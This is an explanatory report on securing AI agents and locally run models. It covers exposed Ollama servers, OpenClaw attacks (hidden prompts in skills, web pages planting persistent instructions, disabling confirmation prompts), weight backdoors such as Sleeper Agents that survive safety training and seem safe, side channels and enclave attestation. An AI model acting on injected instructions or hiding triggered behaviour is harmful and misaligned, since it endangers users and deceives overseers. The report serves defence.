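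Limiting what the agent can access and store is more effective. ThaiCERT advises running OpenClaw inside a virtual machine with restricted permissions. Malware inside that machine gets the agent's keys but not everything else on the laptop. The expense assistant could have access to one mail folder of receipts instead of the whole mailbox, and its owner could delete old transcripts.

### Model servers left open to the internet

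Programs such as Ollama run the model as a server, which the harness contacts through a network port. Normally only programs on the same computer can reach the server. If the owner opens the port to the internet, anyone can use the model, because Ollama's local interface requires no login.

The most thoroughly documented large count comes from *Silent Brothers*, an early 2026 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, their internet scans recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. This total is cumulative and may count one computer several times, because many home connections change address. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once, and about 23,000 hosts turned up repeatedly and account for most of the observations.

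Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security company's advisory from May, gives a higher figure of about 300,000 exposed servers but does not explain how they were counted. Rapid7 found only 7,675 in its scan of November 10. Counting for a single day explains much of the difference from the SentinelLABS total, but not why the result is also well below the 23,000 regular hosts. The scanners may have used different criteria, or some owners may have closed their ports. Either way, 175,000 is a poor estimate of how many servers are open at any moment.

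The sources also disagree about whether Ollama accepts connections from other computers by default. Cyera says it accepts them from any network, while SentinelLABS and KIberblick report that a normal installation accepts them only from the same computer. Docker, a widely used system for running programs in containers, may explain the disagreement. KIberblick notes that Ollama's own Docker example makes the port reachable from outside, and that Docker bypasses a common Linux firewall tool. Some owners have probably opened their servers without realising it.

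Strangers find these servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral set up in October. The first malicious request came within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, about three quarters of which only checked what was on the servers, such as which models were installed. About 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything.

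Rapid7 found signs that outsiders had already accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined, mainly unfamiliar entries in the model lists. Some entries dated from June and were still there in November. On 55 servers, the entries referred to sensitive files such as password files and cloud settings. Rapid7 could not tell whether the attackers had obtained those files.

Some intruders want free computing power. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owner pays for the electricity, and the attack may appear to come from the owner's address.

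Cyera found that a flaw in Ollama let an attacker without a password extract parts of the server's memory, including prompts, chat messages and keys for other services. Without such a flaw, an open port does not in itself let a stranger read the owner's conversations. Ollama has fixed the flaw, and KIberblick lists versions before 0.17.1 as vulnerable. Anyone whose server was open to the internet before it was updated should replace those keys.

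SentinelLABS considers the most serious danger to be tool use on an exposed server without a proper login, because a stranger could carry out actions as well as generate text. It found that 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, but this probably overstates how many could carry out actions, because Ollama reports whether a model can produce tool calls, not whether a harness is connected to run them. If the exposed service includes the harness, a stranger may be able to reach files and accounts just by asking, as happened with OpenClaw.

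### Four OpenClaw cases in ten days

The American non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026) investigated four OpenClaw cases dated January 25 to February 3, 2026. In all four, the weakness was in the harness or its add-ons, so running the model locally would not have prevented them.

In the earliest case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the configuration file, and gained full control of the agent's container by typing requests into the chat window.

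The second case, a day later, involved skills, the packages of instructions and code that users download to give OpenClaw new abilities. Researchers uploaded a skill with a hidden malicious prompt that could run any code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. The researchers' skill was a demonstration, but criminals were also uploading malicious ones. ThaiCERT reported more than 200 that tried to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they could not review submissions fast enough.

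A flaw reported on February 1 let a web page take over OpenClaw after the user clicked a single link. The attacker could then turn off the agent's requests for user confirmation and run commands directly on the computer, outside the agent's sandbox. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29.

The security company HiddenLayer showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make OpenClaw run a script that added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts. The attacker could then keep sending the agent new commands from a remote server. MITRE blames this partly on OpenClaw's memory, which stores text from web pages, downloaded skills and the user together, without marking how far to trust each one or setting an expiry date.

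Researchers carried out these four attacks, so the attacks show what was possible more than how often it happened. But the number of potential victims grew fast. Adversa AI cites a Censys count in which publicly exposed OpenClaw installations rose from roughly 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. A professional host would probably not have left so many control panels open. The owners were mostly trying out new software, and had given it access to their own mail and passwords.

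### Hostile files and hidden backdoors

A downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways: the file can contain ordinary malicious code, or the weights can encode bad behaviour.

The first kind of file is easier to deal with. Some older formats allow a file to run code as soon as a program loads the model. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about a hundred models containing working malicious code on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and descriptions, and Hugging Face scans uploads. The safety of a newer format still depends on the program that reads the file, and the memory leak in Ollama came from how Ollama processed model files.

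A backdoor in a model's weights contains no code for a virus scanner to find. The model behaves normally until a certain phrase or situation appears in its input, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. A backdoored expense assistant might file correct claims for months, then change the account number when a particular phrase appears in a hotel bill.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. The usual safety training, applied afterwards, did not reliably remove this backdoor. Training on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer than it was.

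Detection has since improved. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, presents a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner uses this tendency and searches for unusual internal patterns when a possible trigger is present. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. It might well catch a model that always inserts the same account number, but a model that writes code with a different subtle flaw each time would be harder to detect. A clean scan therefore makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out.

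Downloading a model from a well-known developer and comparing the file's fingerprint with the published one would rule out tampering along the way, but most people who run models at home don't use the developer's original file. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the quantization formats on exposed hosts were 4-bit. Volunteers make many of these smaller copies, and their fingerprints cannot match the original's. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) also showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized, so the user has to test the exact copy that will run.

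An attacker can also tamper with a good model after installation. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports a weakness in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw with extra safeguards. In a setup with Ollama on a Windows computer, a malicious web page could use the visitor's browser to reach the model server and plant lasting instructions. Restricting a server to connections from the same computer does not fully protect it, because the browser runs on that computer too.

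### Bit flips in graphics memory

Attackers can also change weights while the model is running. In a Rowhammer attack, which researchers have studied since 2014, the attacker reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate this on the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. On an RTX A6000, a single flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

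The attacker needed to run a program on the same card as the victim. NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits. ECC slowed inference by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory on the card tested.

The 2025 attack could ruin a model, but the attacker couldn't control what the model did instead. Several teams went further in 2026, and *GPUBreach*, also from the University of Toronto, used flipped bits to take control of the whole computer. ECC makes such attacks harder but can fail if several bits flip together, and many consumer cards don't offer it. On a personal laptop, an attacker who can already run programs has much easier ways to steal files. The risk is greater on a server where several users or customers share a card.

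### The developer's side

A developer whose model runs on other people's machines can lose control of it. The developer of an open-weight model intentionally lets anyone copy the weights, quantize them or train them further, and cannot recall those copies if it later discovers a fault. SentinelLABS found at least 201 exposed hosts with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules.

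Other developers want to run a proprietary model on a customer's hardware without revealing its weights. Microsoft distinguishes theft of stored weights from theft while a program is using them. Encrypting the file protects the stored weights, but the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. Unless hardware protects the memory of both the main processor and the graphics card, an administrator may be able to read or change the decrypted weights.

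Microsoft recommends releasing the decryption key only to a machine that can prove it is running approved software, and treating the release as a lease that needs regular renewal. If the machine's state changes, the developer does not renew the lease. Equipment without a network connection, such as in a mine or on a ship, has to enforce the conditions itself. The customer could also attack the hardware directly, since they have plenty of time and no one is watching.

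*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025 on attacks and defences for AI that runs on devices. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with intellectual property, mainly the theft of models. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, which use specially designed inputs to make a model give wrong answers, but the review found no papers on defending against them.

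The imbalance in paper counts suggests that this research has done more to protect the developer's property than the person using the device. However, paper counts do not measure risk, and general defences against adversarial inputs exist outside the literature on devices. Protecting the developer can also conflict with protecting the user, because hardware that keeps the device's owner from reading a model makes it harder for them to inspect it for backdoors.

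### A laptop and a company server compared

A personal laptop and a company server both count as the user's own hardware, but they go wrong in different ways.

| | Personal laptop | Managed company server |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Usually up to about 35 billion weights | Can be one of the largest open-weight models |
| Who can read prompts | The user, and malware under the user's account | Administrators, and intruders on the server |
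| Updates and settings | Depend on the user | Specialist staff, if the company has them |
| Loss or theft | Common, as people carry it around | Less likely in a locked room |
| One successful break-in | One person's files and accounts | Possibly every employee's prompts |
| Outside check on the model | Rare | Possible before installation |

The server concentrates data much as a cloud provider does, but for fewer people. Cyera lists companies that use Ollama as a shared internal assistant first among those most at risk from the flaw, because the server's memory could contain any employee's conversation. Rapid7 found that 28% of exposed servers had embedding models, which programs use to search documents by meaning, and suspects that many of these servers were connected to internal files.

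Companies often add a gateway, a program that forwards employees' requests to different models and holds the keys for all of them. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attackers who exploited an exposed LiteLLM gateway, collected credentials and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Such a gateway can undo much of the benefit of carefully protecting the model server.

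Exposure to the internet is a growing problem for companies as well as hobbyists. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Censys finding that the number of AI-related systems exposed on the internet rose by 63% in nine months.

A company with competent staff has options that a laptop owner usually lacks. It can keep the server off the public internet, require a login, approve models and skills before anyone installs them, and store logs on a separate machine where an intruder cannot easily erase them. It can also put the rules for tool calls on a machine that employees do not control.

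When the employee with the Berlin receipts uses the company server, outside providers don't see the claim, but the employer's administrators may be able to read every prompt. This hardly matters for an expense claim, which the employer will see anyway, but it would matter if the employee asked the same assistant about an illness or a complaint against a manager. A model on a personal laptop would be more private for those questions, even if it gave weaker answers.

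## What timing, message sizes and shared caches reveal

When an employee sends the Berlin claim to a cloud model over hotel Wi-Fi, TLS hides the bank details from the network's operator, but not the size and timing of the encrypted packets. Security researchers call a leak like this, through something other than the data itself, a side channel. Language models have several, and an observer can use most of them without defeating the encryption or breaking into a server.

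### Why language models leak

A model produces its answer one token at a time. Most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS adds a roughly fixed number of bytes to whatever it encrypts, so a longer token makes a longer packet.

Response speed varies too. Some optimizations generate predictable text faster, and others let the server skip work it already did for an earlier prompt. They save a lot of computing, but they make response times depend on what the answer contains or on what somebody asked before.

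### From token lengths to topics

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky, 2024) showed how to get the length of every token from an encrypted stream. Some assistants sent each token in its own message. Others resent the whole answer so far with each new token, so the difference in size between one packet and the next gave the new token's length. An answer beginning "The receipt is missing" might give the lengths 3, 8, 3 and 8, counting spaces. Many word sequences fit that pattern, but few sound like an assistant's answer, and a language model trained for the task can pick out the likely ones.

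*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents in companies, reports that the method reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. Responses can reveal the prompt, because assistants often repeat the question. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts AI models, responded in March 2024 by adding a string of random length to each streamed token.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recover only the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart by the size and timing of the encrypted packets. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café network could collect this data.

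Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic, and recall, the share of on-topic conversations that it flags. A score of 100% means perfect separation. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, usually from packet sizes alone. The best scores were between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models, and the lowest of these best scores was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

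The test was easier than real surveillance in some ways. The target was essentially one question, asked in short exchanges over clean connections, whereas people talk about politics or illness in many ways. But McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations and more training data to help an observer.

### One conversation in 10,000

A sensitive topic is rare in ordinary traffic, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an observer watches a million conversations, 100 of them on the topic, and the classifier catches 20 of those. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other conversations that it wrongly flags.

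| False-alarm rate | Wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 20 | 67% |

If one conversation in 50,000 is on the topic an observer is looking for, and the observer's classifier catches every one, a false-alarm rate of 1% would make about 998 of every 1,000 flags wrong. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in 50,000 of the conversations on other topics.

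McDonald and Bar Or's data can't establish their projection that, for 17 models, an observer could catch 5% to 20% of such conversations with no false alarms. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on the 11,716 background questions, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900 (at 95% confidence), and then only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The test probably used fewer questions, because most of them went into training. The researchers call the figures an extrapolation and advise reading them conservatively.

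A classifier with 7% precision could still do harm. A police force that wants a shortlist for closer surveillance might accept it, and the innocent people on the list would never know why they were there. The observer can also wait for a second flag on the same person. Two flags are much stronger evidence than one if the classifier's errors are independent, but they may not be. A law student who often asks about financial crime, for example, could set off the classifier repeatedly.

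The researchers reported the problem to providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. All the measurements on the 28 models predate these fixes.

### Drafting several tokens at once

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them at once and keeps the correct ones. Predictable passages therefore come out several tokens at a time and difficult ones more slowly, so the timing of the stream depends on the text.

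*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) showed that padding every token to the same length, a simple defence against the token-length leak, does not fully protect prompts. Packets still differed in size because they held different numbers of tokens, and the attack identified prompts with more than 50% accuracy. It used fingerprinting, which matches traffic to patterns recorded earlier and is easier than reading an unknown text.

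Timing alone can also leak information. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who used the delays from such shortcuts to tell prompts apart. In some scenarios where the attacker did more than observe, the method also recovered sensitive information. Another team found that total response time can reveal which language a model is translating into, because some languages need more tokens.

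### Shared prompt caches

An attacker who exploits a prompt cache needs only to be a customer of the same provider and doesn't have to see the victim's traffic. The cache keeps the server's intermediate calculations for recent prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server reuses those calculations, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. Caching is especially useful for agents, because their harness resends most of the conversation at every step.

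If all customers share one cache, a fast response can mean that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have sent by chance, and compared response times for new and repeated beginnings. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI, one of the seven, did so for a model that turns text into numbers for search, but kept each organisation's cache separate for the chat model tested.

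The timing signal was fairly reliable for long prompts, with an average precision of around 0.8 for most providers, but it fell to chance as the shared text got shorter. Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown prompts token by token and failed. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and each guess was itself added to the cache, which spoiled any repeat measurement. Another team had recovered prompts this way in a simulation, but needed more than 200 measurements per token and the ability to clear the cache.

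In practice, an attacker can therefore use the leak mostly to confirm a guess. Gu and colleagues suggest that prompts built from a known template, with blanks for personal details, might be easier targets. Many agents use such templates. An attacker who had the expense assistant's standard instructions would need to guess only what came next, such as a name or a cost centre, but such a short match would be hard to detect.

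After the researchers contacted them, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. Sharing a cache within an organisation is usually acceptable, but it might let one employee test guesses about what another had asked.

### Recognising an agent at work

A chatbot's traffic is mostly a steady stream of text, but an agent's also has pauses while a tool runs, bursts when files arrive and repeated calls to the model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and custom versions of ChatGPT. When an agent made an image, for example, a short text description came first, then a wait, then a large burst of data. Padding each token does little to disguise such patterns.

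Their classifier distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents was in use, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.866 out of 1. When users could also choose agents outside the monitored set, the median score stayed above 0.80. The researchers assumed that the user talked to one agent at a time and that the observer could tell when a conversation began.

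The agents a person uses can reveal something about their occupation. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer it with three guesses among 12 broad groups. One of the guesses was correct for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and for 58.9% of simulated users across all jobs. In a study of 49 real people, the figure was 69.1%. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

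Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to identify the task instead of the agent. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran small teams of agents on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Their classifier identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent in the team, its accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the agents were organised. But all the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the classifier could choose only among the ten kinds of task it had trained on. When it was trained on teams organised one way and tested on teams organised another way, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

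Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, got weaker results in a more varied test. They recorded 3,114 runs of agents whose harness, in some cases Claude Code, ran on the machine under observation, and tried 13 existing traffic analysis methods on them. The best method identified which of five scenarios a run belonged to 72.7% of the time. The methods often confused checking scientific evidence with answering general questions, since both involve searching, reading and writing. Accuracy in classifying single steps into 47 kinds was between 35.5% and 46.2%, and most of the correct answers came from a few common kinds, such as searches.

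An observer can probably learn roughly what sort of work an agent is doing, but would struggle to follow each step. A real observer may also see the network addresses, which Li and colleagues hid from their classifiers. If the harness runs on a laptop, the hotel's network operator can usually see that it contacts a mail service, a model provider and the company's finance system, and may guess the agent's purpose without a classifier. If the harness runs in the cloud, it connects to tools from the provider's data centre, where the hotel cannot see those connections.

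### What other software can learn from a local model

When the model runs on the user's own laptop, it shares the processor with other programs. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that such a program could recover both the prompt and the answer without special privileges.

The leak comes from a table in the model file with one row for each possible token. When the model reads or writes a token, the processor normally looks up that token's row, and the row stays briefly in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Another program that shares the same copy of the file can tell from loading times which rows are cached. The model writes answers one token at a time, so the other program can also see the order of the tokens. The model handles the tokens of a prompt together, so their order is lost, and the researchers trained a language model to arrange them in a sensible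 order.

On average, the recovered answers differed from the originals by 5.2% at the character level, and the recovered prompts by 17.3%. Longer prompts were recovered much less accurately. At around 200 tokens, only about a third of the text matched character by character, though the general meaning was mostly preserved. An agent's input is often many times longer. The attack worked on all ten programs tested when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine when it also used a GPU. The tenth program did the table lookup on the GPU.

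For most laptop owners, this attack is not the main worry, because malware that can open the agent's transcripts doesn't have to reconstruct them from cache timings. The attack matters more if the spying program can't open the transcripts, for example because it runs under another user's account, or if the harness keeps none. Even then, the program needs read access to the model file or an operating system that merges identical memory.

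### The same leaks under each placement

| Placement | What a network observer can measure | What others sharing the machine or service may learn |
|---|---|---|
| All on a personal laptop | Connections to tools and websites, but no model traffic | Text of prompts and answers, through the processor cache |
| Model on a company server | Model traffic between the employee and the server | Whether a colleague sent a particular text, if they share a prompt cache |
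| Harness on laptop, model in ordinary cloud | Model traffic and the harness's connections to tools | Whether another customer sent a particular text, if they share a prompt cache |
| All in ordinary cloud | Traffic between the user and the agent | The same |
| Harness and model in enclave | Traffic between the user and the agent | The same, if the enclave serves several users from one cache |

Running the model locally removes the clearest signal, but a network observer can still learn something from the agent's tool traffic. Li and colleagues repeated their test after removing all model calls from the recordings, which left roughly the traffic a network would carry if the model were local. Eight methods identified the right scenario between 39% and 63% of the time, while always guessing the most common scenario would be right about a third of the time.

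An enclave encrypts the content, but its answers still cross the network in packets of the same sizes as they would without one, unless someone adds a defence. Forough and colleagues list leaks from token-by-token inference among the six open problems for agents in enclaves. The host also becomes a more important observer. It cannot read the prompt, but it can measure everything that enters or leaves the enclave, with very little network noise. Its physical access to the machine also makes direct attacks on the memory possible.

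### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each token | Topic-recognition score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% on a resistant model, and further on most others | Text arrives in bursts |
| Adding dummy packets | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
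| Separate prompt cache for each user | No cache leak between users | Less reuse of earlier work |
| Delaying answers that use the cache | Hides the cache from everyone | Users lose the extra speed, but the provider still saves computing |
| Separate copy of the model file for each local program | Stops the tested processor-cache attack, unless the operating system merges identical memory | 17% slower loading, and about 32% more memory with two or more copies running |

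The first three rows come from McDonald and Bar Or, the next two from Gu and colleagues and the last from Gao and colleagues. Intel also offers a feature that divides the processor cache between programs, but usually only on server chips.

A drop of about five points in the topic-recognition score matters more when the topic is rare. The classifier scored 98.6% on OpenAI's own service for GPT-4o mini, and its projected precision was still 100% when it caught half of the target conversations. On Microsoft's service for the same model, it scored 93.4%, and its projected precision fell to 2.3% when it caught only a tenth of them. This may be why McDonald and Bar Or say both that no defence removes the leak and that padding probably makes current attacks impractical.

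Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide much more, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and slows down the answers. Random delays add less overhead but give less protection.

Separate caches may also slow agents more than chatbots. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to reduce speed only slightly, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. But everyone who uses the same agent sends the same standard instructions, which can be long. A provider could share the calculations for those instructions alone and keep the rest of each prompt separate.

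Agents can give up streaming more easily than chatbots can, because nobody needs to read a tool call while the model is writing it. The harness can usually wait for the complete answer, so an observer sees one large response instead of hundreds of small packets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash already came close to this by sending about 55 tokens in each message, and the attack's projected precision against it was below 1%.

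An observer would still see the number of calls and the pauses between them. Pouryousef and colleagues removed all size information from their data, and their classifier still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. To hide that pattern, a provider or harness would have to add dummy traffic or change the timing of a whole task. Zhang and colleagues did an initial analysis of such measures for agents, but nobody has established how much delay and extra traffic these measures would need.

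## How enclaves and attestation work

An ordinary server has to decrypt the Berlin claim before the model can work on it. That exposes the claim to the hypervisor, the program that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer. A hypervisor normally has full access to the memory of every machine it runs, so whoever controls it can read a prompt or change an answer. Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and separated networks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a technical primer, points out that these measures are administrative and don't change the hypervisor's access.

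An enclave prevents the hypervisor from reading its memory, because the processor encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never receives. But a remote user can't see the processor, and any server operator can claim to be running an enclave. Attestation lets the user's software check that claim before it sends any data.

### Process enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) shields part of a single program inside an enclave. The operating system and everything else on the machine stay outside, which leaves a small trusted computing base (the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold). But the program has to leave the enclave to read a file or use the network, and protected memory is limited. Forough and colleagues consider SGX best for small, sensitive parts of an agent, such as the code that handles credentials.

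Two newer designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, shield a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. An existing agent can usually run in one unchanged. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models in both SGX and TDX and found TDX considerably easier to work with. But the user has to trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine, and a flaw in it can expose the agent.

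AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory, but encryption alone is not enough. A small separate processor on the chip creates a key for each virtual machine, and the memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip. The hypervisor still controls which physical memory each virtual machine uses. Without decrypting anything, it could swap two pages or put back an old copy of one, which might restore a spending limit that the agent had since lowered. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and the hardware checks the table when software accesses memory.

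Users of SEV-SNP still have to trust AMD, including its firmware and its handling of keys. They also have to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware physically. Asad and colleagues note that this is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is designed not to trust. Side channels remain a risk, and the host can always switch the machine off.

### Phones and graphics processors

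Many phones have Arm processors with TrustZone, which divides the system into a "normal world" and a "secure world". The phone's manufacturer typically controls the secure world and uses it for a few fixed jobs, such as face recognition and copy protection. The secure world has little room for a language model or for software from several companies that distrust one another.

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds a world for protected virtual machines, called realms, and another for the firmware that switches between worlds. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) explains that the processor checks every access to physical memory against a table that only this firmware can change. A device can create and remove realms as needed, whereas TrustZone's secure memory is fixed in advance. Nobody was selling hardware that supported CCA when researchers at Imperial College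 London published a CCA system for agents in April 2026.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so these need protection too. NVIDIA added it with its H100 chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the protected GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, which encrypts data before sending it over the untrusted link to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the data and holds it unencrypted in its own memory, behind access controls. An attacker would have to open the chip package to read that memory physically, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. Much of the firmware is secret, so the researchers had to reconstruct the design from intercepted messages and patents.

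Later chips protect more of the connections. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation can encrypt traffic between GPUs, and NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system extends this protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs.

| Type | What it shields | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Operating system, GPU |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Hypervisor, and the GPU unless it has its own protection |
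| Arm TrustZone | Fixed services chosen by the device's maker | Ordinary apps and most outside developers' code |
| Arm CCA | Many virtual machines on one device or server | Main operating system and hypervisor |
| NVIDIA H100 and later | Data and weights on the GPU, and the link to it | Everything on the main processor, which needs its own enclave |

### The attestation exchange

Suppose the expense assistant runs in a confidential virtual machine, and a program on the employee's laptop, the client, has to send it the hotel bill. A typical exchange has five steps.

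1. The client picks a fresh random number, *n*, and sends it to the server.
2. Code inside the enclave creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory, and asks the hardware for a report that includes *n* and the public key, *k*.
3. The hardware adds the measurement, *m*, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the code it loaded at launch, and the firmware version, *v*. It signs the report with a key that traces back to a secret built into the chip during manufacture.
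4. The client checks the report.
5. If every check succeeds, the client encrypts the hotel bill so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

The client's decision in step 4 fits on one line:

accept ⇔ S ∧ (n′ = n) ∧ (v ≥ v₀) ∧ (m ∈ M) ∧ (k′ = k)

S means that the signature is valid and that its certificates lead back to the chip's maker. The values n′ and k′ come from the report, while n is the number the client sent and k is the key the client is about to use. v₀ is the oldest firmware the client accepts, and M is its list of approved measurements. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the client rejects the server if any check fails.

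| Check left out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Signature chain (S) | An ordinary server could make up a report |
| Random number (n′ = n) | The host could reuse an old report, for example from an enclave whose private key has since leaked |
| Firmware (v ≥ v₀) | A genuine chip could pass while running firmware with a known hole |
| Measurement (m ∈ M) | The host could load its own program into a genuine enclave and have it copy every prompt |
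| Public key (k′ = k) | The host could pass on another enclave's genuine report and offer its own key with it, then read everything the client sends |

In practice, a client that uses a GPU needs evidence about the GPU as well as the main processor. Intel's TDX has four further registers for measurements taken after launch, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds. A careful client also checks whether the chip's maker has revoked any of the certificates.

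A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the developer has built in a function that copies prompts to a log, the enclave will run it as written and still produce a correct attestation. A standard report also doesn't show where the machine is, which matters because the design relies on whoever has physical control of it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence about the data centre to Intel's reports.

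### Linking a measurement to source code

A measurement is a long string of digits that is useful to an outsider only once someone has read the program's source code, compiled it and got the same string. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that compiling the same code gives exactly the same result every time. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as the compiler inserting the time of day or processing files in a different order on another computer. Changing even one bit gives a completely different measurement.

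Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 enclave projects. This was impossible for 88 of them, because the developers had not published both the source code with build instructions and something to compare the result with. The researchers compiled 25 of the other 27 and obtained the right measurement for ten, though three of those required information from the developers that wasn't public. They therefore failed to reproduce the measurements of 91% of the projects. Only one of the 12 developers they interviewed treated reproducibility as a priority.

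Most of the projects came from a list of open-source SGX software, so the figure is not an estimate for AI services. But their developers chose enclaves for security, and most still left users with a measurement that nobody outside could interpret. The platform's own software presents the same difficulty. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) notes that customers must trust that the TDX software Intel signs matches the version reviewers have read.

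A few skilled people could compile the program and publish their measurements, so ordinary users don't have to compile it themselves. Another approach, attestable builds, runs the compiler in an enclave, which signs a statement linking the source code to the finished program. Separate builds then don't have to produce identical results, but users must also trust the build enclave.

Even with reproducible builds, a provider can publish one program and run a different one for a single customer. If the client downloads its list of approved measurements from the provider, the provider can send that customer a list that includes the other program's measurement. A public log makes this much riskier for the provider. Anyone can read the log, the provider can add entries but not remove them, and the client rejects any measurement that isn't in it. Targeting one customer would therefore leave a permanent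 public record of the special version. Somebody still has to inspect new entries, because a version can be in the log without being safe.

### A worked case: solstone

Solstone, a personal journal program from the small company sol pbc, can organise the journal with a model on the user's own computer. For people whose computers are too old, the company runs the same model on confidential hardware in Microsoft's cloud. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), a November post on the company's blog, explains what the program checks before it sends any text.

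The program runs every check on the user's device. It verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh signed statement of what the machine booted, and separate evidence from the GPU. It rejects firmware below a minimum version. The approved measurements are part of the open-source program the user installed, so the company can't change them for one person without distributing a different program. If any check fails, the program sends nothing and doesn't fall back to an unprotected server.

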